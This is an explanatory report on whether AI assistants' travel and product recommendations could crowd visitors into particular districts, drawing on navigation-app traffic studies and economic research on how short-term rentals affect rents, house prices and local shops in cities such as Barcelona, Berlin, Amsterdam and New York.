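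Comparing a brand with its rivals can't rule out a sudden interest in that one brand. Someone may open a chat because a friend has just praised a Garmin, and would have looked it up whatever the assistant answered. Only an experiment that randomly varied the recommendation could exclude this. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI affects consumers' behavior, and they do not disclose how many people they studied. They had no data on purchases, and they studied brands rather than places.

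A brand's position in the answer made no reliable difference, although position often matters when people choose from a ranked list. Less familiar brands did not reliably gain more than familiar ones, whereas the least documented cities gained most in the Wikipedia experiment. But the researchers deliberately chose widely recognized brands, so they had few obscure ones to test.

### Two visits per hundred answers

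A follow-up study of individual products, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), matched assistants' answers to later visits at 20 large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, 2.07 in every 100 answers that named a specific product there led to a visit to the product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in earlier weeks. The result held in a separate five-month period.

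That is a hundredfold increase, but about 98% of the answers did not lead to a visit within a day. Deloitte's much higher figures are compatible with this because they count people who have acted on AI travel advice at least once. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of leading someone to act, a person who gets 30 answers has about a 45% chance of acting at least once.

Travellers may follow a larger share of recommendations than shoppers do, because a visitor who asks where to have dinner will probably eat somewhere that evening. Someone who asks about running watches can decide not to buy one.

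Businesses also have trouble seeing this influence. In the follow-up study, 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign of having come through a link from the assistant, and 54% came after a web search. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on American desktop computers led to a recorded click to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A hotel that counts only guests who arrive through a ChatGPT link could miss most of those who first heard of it through ChatGPT.

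Shi and colleagues also provide part of the comparison that audits lack. Across all households combined, clicks from ChatGPT were spread more evenly over websites than clicks from Google, but within individual households they were not. This could happen if ChatGPT sent different households to different specialist sites, much as Spotify's personalized recommendations sent listeners to different podcasts. The data end in July 2025 and cover websites of every kind, so they can't show whether travellers would also spread out across a city.

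### Bookings and footfall

Booking data come closer to showing where people go. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which has a built-in assistant called Wendao. By July 2025, 6.1% of these users had tried it. Attractions were the most common subject, at 42% of requests. When people asked about hotels, their hotel orders clustered just after the chat.

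This does not show that the chats caused the orders, because people who are about to book a hotel have good reason to ask about hotels. Shopping episodes ended in an order 43% of the time when users alternated between the assistant and ordinary hotel searches, compared with 18% when they used only the assistant. Those who alternated may simply have been more serious about travelling.

Wendao's users also differ in age from those in Deloitte's American survey. On Ctrip, 10.7% of people aged 50 or over had tried the assistant, compared with 4.6% of those under 24. If assistants built into booking sites appeal most to older travellers, the districts those travellers like could be affected first, contrary to what surveys of general AI use suggest.

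Yan and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment on Ctrip that compared how a reasoning and a non-reasoning travel assistant affected browsing and purchases. *Persuasive or Neutral* (2025) reports a randomized experiment on how people used the chat feature of Tern, a trip-planning app. Comparing two versions of an assistant can show which one leads to more purchases, but not how many guests a hotel gains when an assistant names it.

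The most alarming figures are the least well supported. iChongqing's *AI’s Growing Role in China’s Travel Market on Display During Holiday Boom* (2026) cites unnamed research showing that the top three attractions in an answer supposedly get more than 80% of bookings on some AI platforms, while attractions left out lose about two thirds of their traffic. If these figures held for visits in general, they would be strong evidence of concentration. But the article does not explain whether "traffic" means visitors or clicks, or how popular the attractions were beforehand. It also reports that travel platforms saw a 24-fold rise in AI-assisted ticket purchases for attractions over the Spring Festival holiday, without giving the starting number.

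No study from 2026 has measured whether an assistant's recommendations change how many people visit a restaurant or street. Chen and colleagues only assume in their projection that diners follow the models' recommendations. Researchers could test this directly by randomly varying which of several equally suitable restaurants an assistant names, then counting the customers at each. Iannelli and Ai propose the same kind of experiment for products.

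### What navigation apps did to side streets

Navigation apps have given millions of people individual advice about shared streets for many years. In *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues describe how apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, in 2017. Residents could not get out of their driveways, and in January 2018 the town closed dozens of side streets to most outside drivers during rush hour. In October 2024, drivers who followed Google Maps around a highway queue jammed villages in an Italian mountain area.

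It doesn't take many drivers to crowd a small street. Suppose 6,000 cars an hour use a highway, and an app diverts 5% of them to a street that normally carries 60. The street now has 360 cars an hour, or one every ten seconds, while traffic on the highway has fallen by only 5%.

A Google study simulated traffic in Salt Lake City in 2021 and found that Google Maps reduced travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average, according to Cornacchia and colleagues. Outsiders can't replicate the study. But even if its figures are right, they don't contradict what happened in Leonia, because a city's drivers can save time on average while traffic on one street becomes unbearable.

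Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They built the trips from GPS records of private cars and got routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. Some simulated drivers followed these routes, while the rest took a slightly imperfect version of the fastest route. They raised the share of drivers following the services' routes from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and counted how many road segments carried at least one car.

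| City | Change in road segments used at full adoption | Share of emissions on main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | −12% to −14% | 18% to 36% | 70–80% |
| Milan | −4% to −7% | 10% to 26% | 100% for Google Maps and TomTom, 60–70% for others |
| Rome | −10% to −14% | 26% to 34% | 20–70%, depending on the service |

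At low adoption rates, drivers used slightly more of the road network than they did without navigation apps. Somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption, they began to use less of it, because the apps tend to give the same route to everyone making the same trip. Results were similar when drivers used a mixture of apps, which makes sense given that the apps' routes overlapped by 70% to 97% on average.

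The main roads in the table make up only about 6% of each city's network. In these simulations the apps moved traffic toward highways and large arteries, the opposite of what happened in Leonia. This is probably because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the apps could not react to jams as they formed. The highway is usually fastest on an ordinary day, but side streets can be faster when it is blocked.

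### When shared routes help

Whether navigation apps reduce a city's emissions depends partly on how many drivers use them. In heavy traffic in Florence, emissions fell by about 27% at the best adoption rate, but part of that reduction disappeared as more drivers followed the apps. In Rome, the best reductions averaged only 3.3%, and at high adoption rates four of the six services increased emissions, by up to 9.1% for Bing. An app may therefore reduce emissions in a trial with a few thousand users but increase them once it becomes popular.

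The effect also depends on spare road capacity. When roads were nearly empty, emissions generally fell as adoption rose, although three services raised them slightly in Rome at full adoption. Cars rarely delay one another on an empty road, so it does little harm if everyone takes the same route.

Live congestion data let an app stop recommending a detour once it has become as slow as the highway, which prevents the worst jams, but they also lead the app to recommend the detour in the first place. Apps sent drivers through Leonia because their data showed that the highway was blocked and the side streets were not. As congestion theory predicts, an app that looks only for each driver's fastest route will keep sending cars down a residential street until that street is no longer faster, well after the traffic has become a problem for the people who live there.

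Travel recommendations adjust much more slowly than routes, which an app can change within minutes. A couple who book a nonrefundable room in March for a week in August can't change their plans when the neighborhood turns out to be packed. Hundreds of others may have booked rooms there before the first guest arrives. By the time reviews mention the crowds, the season may be over.

Choosing where to eat lunch is closer to driving, since visitors can check how busy a restaurant is and walk to another. But an assistant still needs live data, which it may not have.

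Feedback on travel recommendations is also less complete than feedback on driving routes. Drivers get stuck in the jams they cause, so a navigation company that wants to keep its users has a reason to prevent jams. Hotel guests do not pay nearby residents' rents, so a company that learned only from guests' reviews would have no reason to send later guests elsewhere.

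## Natural experiments on short-term rentals and rents

Visitors affect rents mainly through landlords, who decide whether to rent a home to a long-term tenant or to short-term guests. Economists have studied that decision closely since Airbnb became popular in the early 2010s.

### When an owner switches to visitors

Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues (2020), in *Do short-term rental platforms affect housing markets?*, reduce the owner's choice to one comparison. An owner lets to visitors if

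*T* − *b* > *Q*

where *T* is the income from visitors, *Q* is the rent from a tenant, and *b* is the owner's cost of hosting, which includes the work and any legal risk. Because *b* differs from owner to owner, a rise in *T* persuades some of them to switch and leaves others where they were.

In Barcelona in 2015, the average tenant paid €735 a month and the average Airbnb listing cost €71 a night, so ten or eleven booked nights brought in about as much as a month's rent. If visitors would book a certain kind of flat for 15 nights a month, it would bring in €1,065, or €330 more than a tenant pays, and owners would switch to short-term rentals if hosting cost them less than €330 a month. If the district then became more popular and visitors would book 18 nights, the difference would grow to €543, and owners with hosting costs between €330 and €543 would switch too. An assistant that sent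 those extra visitors would have reduced the number of homes for tenants even if it never recommended a flat.

Builders can't quickly replace homes lost to short-term rentals, so tenants compete for fewer homes and rents rise. But many listings don't take homes away from tenants, because the host is letting a spare room, their own home while they are on holiday, or a second home that would otherwise stand empty.

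*The economic impacts of shortterm rentals and regulations* (Hidalgo and Velázquez, 2026), a review of 429 papers, describes several other effects. Buyers pay more for flats they could let to visitors. Hosting income helps some residents stay. New restaurants may attract tenants to an area, while noise may put them off. In a few places with very many listings, the nuisance seems to have lowered property values.

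Rents could rise even if no flat is converted to a short-term rental. Landlords often limit rent increases for a sitting tenant because they don't want an empty flat. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire (2024), in *Supply, demand, or stickiness?*, argue that a landlord who could let the flat to visitors risks less by raising the rent. In their Canadian data, rents rose faster where the nightly price of short-term rentals rose. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the loss of homes, because it comes from a regression with control variables rather than from a change in the law.

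### Why cause is hard to show

Rents and Airbnb listings can rise together for reasons unrelated to Airbnb. If a district gets a new park and some good bars, both tenants and visitors will want to be there. In *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2021) found that 1% more Airbnb listings went with 0.1% higher rents in raw American data. The association shrank to about a tenth of that when they allowed for permanent differences between zip codes and compared each zip code only with others in the same metropolitan area in the same month.

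Even then, the zip codes with the most new listings might have been improving faster than their neighbours. Barron and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes the number of listings but should not affect rents in any other way. Their instrument, of a type known as shift-share, multiplies the volume of worldwide Google searches for "airbnb" in a given month (the shift) by the number of restaurants, bars, hotels and similar businesses a zip code had in 2010, before Airbnb was well known (the share).

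Suppose one zip code had 100 of these businesses and another had 20. When the search index climbs from 10 to 60, the instrument rises by 5,000 in the first and by 1,000 in the second. If rents then rise faster in the first zip code just as searches surge, Airbnb is a likely cause, because a local change such as a new park would be unlikely to follow the timing of worldwide searches.

The method would mislead if areas with many restaurants were gentrifying faster over the same years. Barron and colleagues ran several checks for this:

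- House prices in more and less touristy zip codes moved in parallel until 2012, which is when interest in Airbnb began to grow.
- In zip codes that never had an Airbnb listing, the instrument did not predict higher rents or prices.
- When they shuffled the listing numbers at random among zip codes 1,000 times, the apparent effect was statistically insignificant in over 99% of cases.

Together these make gentrification a much less likely explanation, but they can't fully rule out that it sped up after 2012 in the same places where Airbnb grew.

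Researchers can also compare how rents change in a city that restricts short-term rentals and in one that doesn't. This works if rents in the two cities would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful if the first city acted because its rents were already rising unusually fast.

### Small effects that add up in the United States

Barron and colleagues studied the 100 largest American metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2016. In a zip code with the median home-ownership rate (72%), a 1% increase in listings raised rents by 0.018% and house prices by 0.026%. These figures are elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another.

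Rents responded more where fewer owners lived in their own homes. The elasticity was 0.024 where 56% did and 0.014 where 82% did. This fits the mechanism, since owners who live in their homes rarely rent them to visitors all year. Barron and colleagues also found that Airbnb did not change the total number of homes but reduced the number available to long-term tenants.

A 1% increase in listings raised rents by only 0.018%, but the number of listings grew about thirtyfold between 2011 and 2016. In the median zip code, a typical year's growth in listings added $9 to the monthly rent, about a fifth of the actual rent increase.

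Airbnb had a measurable effect even though its listings amounted to only 0.18% of all homes in the median zip code in 2016. This is plausible because someone looking for a flat can choose only among homes that are vacant and for rent, and listings equalled almost 12% of that number. In the top tenth of zip codes, there were more Airbnb listings than vacant homes for rent.

The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it compares neighborhoods within a metropolitan area and so leaves out any rent increase they share. Such increases occur when tenants who can't find a flat in one neighborhood look in the next, which pushes up rents there too. Barron and colleagues report larger effects when they don't limit the comparison to neighborhoods in the same metropolitan area.

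### Barcelona and Madrid

Barcelona had far more Airbnb listings relative to its size. In 2015 they equalled about 2% of all homes and almost 7% of rented ones. Garcia-López and colleagues divided the city into 221 neighborhoods of about 7,000 people each. They estimated that 54 more active listings in a neighborhood, roughly the average number in 2016, raised rents by 1.9% and sale prices by 4.6%. The tenth of neighborhoods with the most Airbnb activity averaged 200 listings, which implies increases of 7% in rents and 17% in sale prices.

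They estimated an average effect on rents of between 1% and 3% across four methods. They allowed each neighborhood its own trend, used a shift-share instrument, checked whether rents had moved in parallel before Airbnb arrived, and looked separately at the streets around the Sagrada Família. That area has many listings but lies outside the city centre. Rents in the centre might have risen anyway because of a general revival. The number of resident households also fell where listings increased, as would be expected if owners were replacing tenants with visitors.

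Chaves (2024), in *The Effect of Short-Term Rentals on House Prices and Residential Mobility*, used a shift-share instrument in Madrid and found that 100 more entire-home listings in a neighborhood raised house prices by 2%. Near the historic center, listings had raised prices by a total of about 20% by 2018, nearly 40% of the actual rise there. Madrid's neighborhoods have about 25,000 residents each, so 100 listings in one are fewer per resident than 54 in a Barcelona neighborhood. Chaves did not measure rents.

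House prices rose more than rents in both the American and the Barcelona study, probably because buyers also pay for the chance to host visitors later. The rise in house prices is therefore a poor guide to how much more tenants pay.

### What happened when cities restricted rentals

In Los Angeles County, 18 of the 88 cities severely restricted short-term rentals. Koster and colleagues used the borders between cities to compare similar homes under different rules. Volkhausen (2022), one of the team, reports in a doctoral thesis that the restrictions halved the number of listings and lowered both house prices and rents by about 2%, with larger effects in areas popular with tourists. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated fall in house prices was about 5%.

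Comparing the two sides of a border works better for studying home prices than rents. Someone who buys on the side that restricts short-term rentals gives up the chance to host, so the price gap shows how much buyers value that chance. But tenants can rent on either side. As Garcia-López and colleagues point out, a shortage of rental homes should therefore raise rents on both sides, and a comparison across the border would miss the increase.

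Berlin restricted short-term rentals in two stages. From May 2016 the city effectively banned short-term rentals without a permit, and many listings that had been available for more than half the year disappeared. From August 2018 hosts also had to display a registration number, which mostly drove out people who let their homes occasionally. *Airbnb and Rental Markets* (Duso, Michelsen and colleagues, 2021) matched the listings to rental advertisements with exact addresses.

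They estimated, using the 2016 reform, that each additional near-permanent listing within 250 metres raised the asking rent by 16.5 cents per square metre, or 1.8%. Each additional one in the same block meant 0.6 fewer homes for rent. For listings of entire homes of any kind, the estimated rent increase was 7 cents using the first reform and 3 cents using the second. A later version of the study, which Hidalgo and Velázquez cite, lowers the estimate of rental homes displaced by each commercial listing to between 0.23 and 0.37. In both versions, occasional hosts matter much less than owners who let to visitors most of the year.

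By the start of 2023, 38 Canadian cities had introduced rules that let people offer short-term rentals only in the home where they live. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire compared 314 neighborhoods in these cities with 484 others in the same provinces, accounting for the rules' different starting dates. Rents in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rules took effect. Afterwards, rents in the regulated neighborhoods were about 3% lower than they would otherwise have been (0.096 standard deviations of log rent, where one standard deviation is 0.301). That is C$36 a month on the average Canadian rent of 2023.

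That is a fairly large effect. By the same kind of conversion, the rules cut the share of homes that hosts let to visitors for most of the year by very roughly 45%, and the American elasticity would predict that such a cut lowers rents by only about 1%. The Canadian estimate would be too high if some of the cities introduced other measures to lower rents at the same time.

### A French figure that is a hundred times too large

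One estimate looks far out of line with all of these. Allam, Breuillé and Le Gallo (2026) state in the abstract of *From Sharing to Capitalizing* that a 1% increase in the density of short-term rentals raises French house prices by 11% on average. Hidalgo and Velázquez repeat the figure and call it an order of magnitude larger than comparable American estimates.

The claim that every 1% increase in density raised prices by 11% can't be right as worded, because doubling a town's density would then raise its house prices more than a thousandfold.

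The mistake is probably in the abstract's description of the result. Le Gallo's (2023) slides from an earlier presentation of the research, *Short-term rentals and the economy in France*, include the regression table. Price and density are both in logarithms and the coefficient is 0.109, so 1% more density goes with 0.109% higher prices, and a doubling with about 8%. The slides' coefficients for central cities (0.092) and non-touristic countryside (0.086) match the 9.2% and 8.6% that Hidalgo and Velázquez report for those areas.

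Even the corrected figure is about four times the American elasticity for house prices. Part of the gap may come from the method. The French regression relies on an instrument and a list of local characteristics to account for lasting differences between towns, rather than a fixed effect for each municipality, which would remove them. The study also covers only prices, not rents. *Does Airbnb Disrupt the Private Rental Market?* examined eight French cities and found that a higher density of Airbnb listings raised rents in Lyon, Montpellier and Paris but had no significant effect in the other five.

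### How the estimates compare

| Study | Place | Change in short-term rentals | Rents | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues | United States | 1% more listings | +0.018% | +0.026% |
| Garcia-López and colleagues | Barcelona | 54 more listings in a small neighborhood | +1.9% | +4.6% |
| Chaves | Madrid | 100 more listings in a neighborhood | – | +2% |
| Volkhausen | Los Angeles County | Restrictions that halved listings | −2% | −2% |
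| Duso and colleagues | Berlin | One more near-permanent listing within 250 metres | +1.8% | – |
| Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire | Canada | Rules that limit hosts to their own homes | About −3% | – |
| le Gallo | France | 1% higher density of listings | – | +0.11% |

The American and Barcelona results agree more closely than they seem to. In a Barcelona neighborhood with 54 listings, a 1% increase is about half a listing, which raises rents by 0.019% according to the Barcelona estimate. The American estimate for a 1% increase in listings is 0.018%.

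The Berlin estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. The Barcelona estimate implies that each extra listing raises rents by about 0.035%, while in Berlin one near-permanent listing raised them by 1.8%, some 50 times as much. The type of listing explains only part of the gap, because the Berlin effect for entire homes of any kind (7 cents, or about 0.8%) is still more than 20 times as large. The Berlin figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of listings in a busy district, since 50 more flats on Airbnb would then nearly double nearby rents. Duso and colleagues found that each extra listing tended to have a smaller effect in districts that already had many.

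### New York's ban

The largest American crackdown on short-term rentals began in September 2023, when New York City started to enforce Local Law 18. The law requires hosts who offer stays of less than 30 days to register with the city, and it excludes most entire flats. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish? (2026)*, an analysis in a data newsletter, reports that short-term listings on Airbnb fell from almost 13,000 to around 1,600.

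Rents in the city have nevertheless risen by about 11% since then. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC’s short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* emphasizes this increase and concludes that the law has not made housing more affordable. But rents might have risen even faster without the law, so the increase alone does not show whether the law affected them.

The newsletter analysis deals with this by comparing neighborhoods in the same borough that had many Airbnb listings before the ban with those that had few, and it adjusts for new construction. Its best estimate is that the ban saved the typical renter $52 a year. The confidence interval runs from an extra cost of $71 to a saving of $175, so the data are compatible with no effect. The figures come from asking rents, which can differ from what tenants pay.

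Scholars have so far focused more on the law's effects on other businesses. Hidalgo and Velázquez cite a study on restaurants and another that found hotel rates rose by $14 to $19 a night after the ban.

A saving of $52 is far less than the American elasticity would suggest. Listings fell by about 88%, which at an elasticity of 0.018 would lower rents by 3.7%. Someone who pays $3,000 a month would save about $1,300 a year, well outside the interval. In Canada, the same elasticity predicted too small an effect. It was measured while listings were growing from a low base, and it seems to be only a rough guide to what happens when a city removes most of its listings at once.

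### Why a ban can leave rents almost unchanged

New York had few short-term rentals to convert. Before the ban, they made up 0.59% of the city's rental homes, equal to about five months of new building. Suppose rents fall by 1% whenever the number of rental homes grows by 1%. Someone paying $3,000 a month would then have saved about $210 a year if every banned listing had gone to a tenant, and about $105 if half had. The $105 saving is inside the interval, so we can't tell from the analysis whether the ban had no effect on rents or worked about as well as could be expected.

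The local news site Hell Gate made the potential effect sound much greater in early 2024, reporting that converting every short-term rental would nearly triple the number of available units. Both descriptions can be accurate because very few flats in New York are vacant at any one time. A sudden release of flats would help people looking that month, but once they had moved in, rents would again depend on the city's total number of homes and how many people want them.

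Many of the homes never went back to ordinary tenants. By January 2024, 44% of the banned listings had left Airbnb, and 42% had stayed but switched to a minimum of 30 nights, which the law allows. A visiting nurse might take such a flat for three months, but a family looking for a permanent home probably wouldn't. In Santa Monica, according to Hidalgo and Velázquez, restrictions removed 60% of entire-home listings without a significant effect on rents, because the homes did not return to the long-term market. In Lisbon, by contrast, landlords turned to long-term tenants when the pandemic stopped tourism. Advertisements for long-term rentals rose by 20%, and rents fell by 4.1%. Owners seem more willing to take tenants when visitors disappear than when a law still allows some hosting.

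Some laws also have little effect on listings until the city can enforce them. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024) found in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* that active Airbnb listings in Chicago fell by 16.4% in the two years after new rules, but the drop was significant only once the platforms began sending the city detailed data.

Comparing neighborhoods can also hide part of a real effect. Suppose a ban returns flats in Midtown to tenants, and some people who would have rented elsewhere in Manhattan move there instead. If rents fall by 0.5% in Midtown and by 0.4% in the rest of the borough, the comparison shows only the difference of 0.1 percentage points. Calder-Wang's model of New York's housing market gives some reason to expect this there. As Garcia-López and colleagues describe the model, Airbnb raised rents even in neighborhoods with few listings. Hidalgo and Velázquez put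 the median renter's loss in that model at about $125 a year, which is also within the newsletter's interval.

In the long run, restrictions on short-term rentals may discourage building. Hidalgo and Velázquez cite a finding that such restrictions reduce residential building permits by 11%, presumably because some owners build or convert homes partly to host visitors. In Sydney, long-term rents rose by 2.7% to 3.6% after the city regulated short-term rentals, though the reason is unclear.

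### What AI recommendations could add

No study has measured how much AI recommendations contribute to short-term rentals or rents, so any figure has to start from an assumption. Suppose AI recommendations make a district more popular, and the number of short-term rentals there rises by 10% as a result. The American elasticity implies that rents would rise by

10 × 0.018% = 0.18%

For a tenant who pays $2,000 a month, that is $3.60 a month, or about $43 a year. The result depends a great deal on the district:

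| Where listings rise by 10% | Rise in rents | On a rent of $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| American zip code where 82% of households own their homes | 0.14% | $2.80 |
| American zip code where 72% do (the median) | 0.18% | $3.60 |
| American zip code where 56% do | 0.24% | $4.80 |
| Barcelona neighborhood with 54 listings | 0.19% | $3.80 |
| Barcelona neighborhood with 200 listings | 0.70% | $14.00 |

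The last row is much higher because 10% of 200 is 20 homes, while 10% of 54 is only five or six. An elasticity assumes that a 10% increase has the same effect everywhere, but the increase takes more homes from tenants in districts that already have many short-term rentals, which are also the districts that assistants are likely to recommend. However, the Barcelona calculation assumes that the hundredth extra listing raises rents as much as the first, and the Berlin results suggest that it may raise them less.

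All five rows are based on a 10% increase, which may require much more than 10% more visitors. Some of the extra visitors would stay in hotels, and others would fill empty nights in flats that owners already let to visitors, which takes no further homes from tenants. Owners would also want to know that the demand will last before buying furniture and giving up a reliable tenant. Some would keep their tenants if bookings could move to another district whenever a company updates its model.

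Where the law caps the number of short-term rentals, extra demand can't legally add more of them. It would raise nightly prices instead, and existing hosts would gain most. If Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire are right about sitting tenants, rents could still rise somewhat where landlords are allowed to switch.

Recommendations that only move visitors around a city also reduce the pressure elsewhere in it. In the ten-district example from the beginning, 10% adoption raised visits to the named district by 90% and lowered them by 10% in each of the other nine. If short-term rentals eventually changed by the same percentages, the American elasticity would mean that a rent of $2,000 a month rose by about $23 in the named district and fell by almost $4 in each of the others. The nine falls total about $34, roughly 50% more than the rise, but only because a constant elasticity assumes that an extra listing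 affects rent less where there are already many. If each listing had the same effect, as in the Barcelona estimate, the rise and the falls would cancel out exactly.

Cheaper rents across town would do little to help tenants in the recommended district. Rents in the other districts might also fall more slowly than rents in the recommended one rose, or not fall at all, if owners in those districts kept their flats for visitors in the hope of a better season. And if an assistant persuaded people to visit this city instead of another, the lower rents would benefit tenants in the other city.

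Researchers could use a similar shift-share instrument to test whether AI recommendations contribute to higher rents. It would combine how often assistants named each neighborhood in an early audit, before many travellers used assistants (the share), with the national growth in AI trip planning (the shift). If listings and then rents rose faster in the neighborhoods that assistants had named most, and only once AI use took off, recommendations would be a plausible cause. Barron and colleagues faced the main difficulty with this approach in their use of restaurants. Assistants may name a neighborhood because people have started to write about it, and such neighborhoods could be getting more expensive anyway.

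## Tourism's effects on shops, services and residents

Tenants can lose a nearby hardware shop, nursery or quiet bar to tourism even if their rent never changes. As visitors bring in more of a street's trade, more of its premises go to businesses that visitors use. Some residents like the new mix, but others move away, which leaves the old shops with fewer local customers.

Researchers have studied tourism's effects on shops much less than its effects on housing. Hidalgo and Velázquez counted 365 papers that assess the effects of short-term rentals. Over 97% deal with the housing market, and 20% deal with tourist trade taking over local shopping streets.

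### How spending decides what opens

*Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities* (Almagro and Domínguez-Iino, 2025) models Amsterdam, where overnight tourist stays rose from 8 million in 2008 to nearly 16 million in 2017. Hotels stayed clustered in the centre, but short-term rentals spread across the city. By 2017, homes that owners let to visitors most of the year made up 6% of the private rental market, and over 20% in some central neighbourhoods.

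The model joins three kinds of decision. Landlords choose between tenants and visitors. Residents and tourists choose where to live or stay, depending on the price and on the businesses nearby. Businesses open wherever they can cover their costs. Each decision affects the others, so the researchers look for a combination of rents, businesses and residents at which nobody has a reason to change. For each kind of business in a district,

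number of businesses = total spending on that kind / (*σ* × fixed costs of one business)

The number *σ* measures how readily customers switch between similar businesses. If it is 5, a business has a fifth of its revenue left after day-to-day costs to cover fixed costs such as the premises.

Tourism can close a shop even if its customers spend as much as before, because fixed costs rise when more businesses compete for space. Suppose a district has 50 businesses that serve visitors and 50 that serve residents, all the same size. Visitors' spending rises by 40%, and residents' spending stays the same. Almagro and Domínguez-Iino use a value at which each 1% rise in the number of businesses raises fixed costs by about 1.5%. At that rate, the district ends up with about 63 businesses for visitors and 45 for residents. The 1.5% comes from an estimate for San Francisco, which the researchers chose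 because it made their model fit Amsterdam best.

From business counts in 22 districts over eleven years, they estimated how many businesses each group of customers supports. They also estimated what three groups of residents would pay to have more of each kind nearby:

| Kind of business | Growth with 10% more tourists | Extra rent older families would pay for 1% more | Singles | Younger families |
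|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist businesses (travel agencies, culture, leisure) | 2.3% | −0.12% | −0.21% | +0.16% |
| Bars | 2.3% | −0.07% | −0.23% | −0.05% |
| Restaurants | 0.5% | +0.03% | +0.32% | −0.14% |
| Food shops | 0.9% | −0.16% | −0.53% | −0.27% |
| Other shops | 2.9% | +0.04% | +0.66% | +0.70% |
| Nurseries | 0% | +0.15% | +0.02% | +0.13% |

A minus sign means that the group would pay to have fewer. Bars are unpopular with all three groups, presumably because their noise reaches more people than they serve. It is less plausible that all three groups would pay to live farther from a grocer, so the individual figures are best treated as rough estimates.

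In the ten-district example, the district the assistant names gets 90% more visitors. Based on the figures in the first column, it would gain roughly 20% more bars and 26% more non-food shops, but under 5% more restaurants. The other nine districts would each get 10% fewer visitors and together lose about as many bars as the named district gained. These changes would take years and would happen only if the assistant kept naming the same district.

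Tourists also prefer districts that already have tourist businesses. Almagro and Domínguez-Iino estimate that tourists will pay about 30% more to stay somewhere with twice as many of these businesses. Visitors attract businesses, which attract more visitors. This feedback loop can happen without AI, but an assistant could start it in a new district, and it might continue after the assistant stopped recommending the place.

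### Who likes the new Amsterdam

Almagro and Domínguez-Iino used the model to compare Amsterdam with and without short-term rentals. If the shops had stayed the same, higher rents would have cost every group the equivalent of 1% to 2% of its income. When the shops could change too, the loss for older families grew to about 4%, while singles and younger families gained 1% to 2%. Bars and tourist businesses grew most in the areas where older families lived. Older families and singles both dislike those businesses, but singles also got more restaurants and clothes shops, which they value highly.

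The researchers call this outcome progressive because older families have the highest incomes of the three groups. But the groups leave out households in social and student housing, so the result doesn't show how the city's poorest residents fared. The analysis also compares two settled states of the city and ignores the years in between, so a retired couple who leave after thirty years and find a new neighborhood they like count as fully adjusted.

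Residents disagree about the remedy for the same reason they disagree about the shops. In the model, a tax on short-term rentals helps all three groups, since everyone prefers lower rent. A tax on tourist businesses helps older families but hurts the other two groups. It hurts singles because fewer tourists come and some restaurants close.

A similar sorting of residents occurred in Madrid. According to Hidalgo and Velázquez, Chaves found that rising house prices near short-term rentals reduced the net number of people moving in. Most of the people displaced had no college degree, while more educated households moved toward these areas.

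### Restaurants open, other shops close

In *The effect of short-term rentals on local consumption amenities*, Hidalgo, Riccaboni and Velázquez (2024) used differences in when and where Airbnb listings appeared in Madrid to estimate their local effects. They found that 14 more Airbnb rooms in a census tract, a very small statistical area, led to almost one more restaurant. The same increase in a whole neighborhood created 11 jobs.

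These effects seem too large to come from the guests alone. Fourteen rooms with two guests each hold 28 people when full, and some of them will eat elsewhere. Perhaps the new restaurants also drew residents and visitors staying in other areas. Some restaurants may have opened in one tract instead of a neighboring one, which would help explain why the response was so small in Amsterdam's much larger districts.

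*When local business faded away*, by the same three researchers, used the city council's records of individual premises to study other businesses. It classed a business as tourist-oriented if tourists spent more there than locals did. Airbnb encouraged such businesses at the expense of those that mainly served locals. This result did not depend on the growth of online shopping or on gentrification, either of which could close a hardware shop even without tourism.

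Hidalgo and Velázquez report that in parts of Portugal where short-term rentals grew, weak firms were more likely to close, surviving firms expanded, and new ones opened to serve tourists. A city that counted only total sales or jobs would see growth and miss the closures. Some closures may be no great loss if the firms were badly run.

Restaurants can come to depend on visitors too. The same review cites a 2026 study that found restaurant spending fell by about 10% when New York tightened enforcement against short-term rentals in 2023. A citywide drop that large would be surprising, because fewer than 13,000 listings can't have housed a tenth of New York's diners. It is more plausible on streets where many of the guests stayed.

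Visitors can also affect safety. In Chicago, according to Hidalgo and Velázquez, banning short-term rentals in particular buildings reduced nearby burglaries by 11%, but the city's wider rules had no detectable effect on overall crime.

### Where people earn and where they spend

Allen, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Welfare*, studied how residents of Barcelona fare when tourists arrive each summer. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with several sections still blank, but it explains well why a city can gain while one of its districts loses. For small changes, the effect on a resident is approximately

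gain = (wage rises, weighted by where the resident earns) − (price rises, weighted by where the resident spends)

Suppose the summer season raises wages in the old town by 5% and prices there by 4%, and nothing changes elsewhere. A teacher lives in the old town, works at a school across the city and spends half of her budget near home, so her real income falls by 2%. A hotel cleaner lives in a suburb, earns his whole wage in the old town and spends a tenth of it there, so his real income rises by 4.6%. If half the city's residents were like her and half were like him, the average resident would gain 1.3%, but everyone living in the old town would lose.

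Allen and colleagues studied who earns and spends where in Barcelona by combining data on wages and commuting with card payments processed by CaixaBank, the city's largest bank, from 2017 to 2019. The card data covered about 165 million transactions a year, worth almost €3 billion. Residents spend mostly near home, so those who live close to the sights are the most exposed to higher prices.

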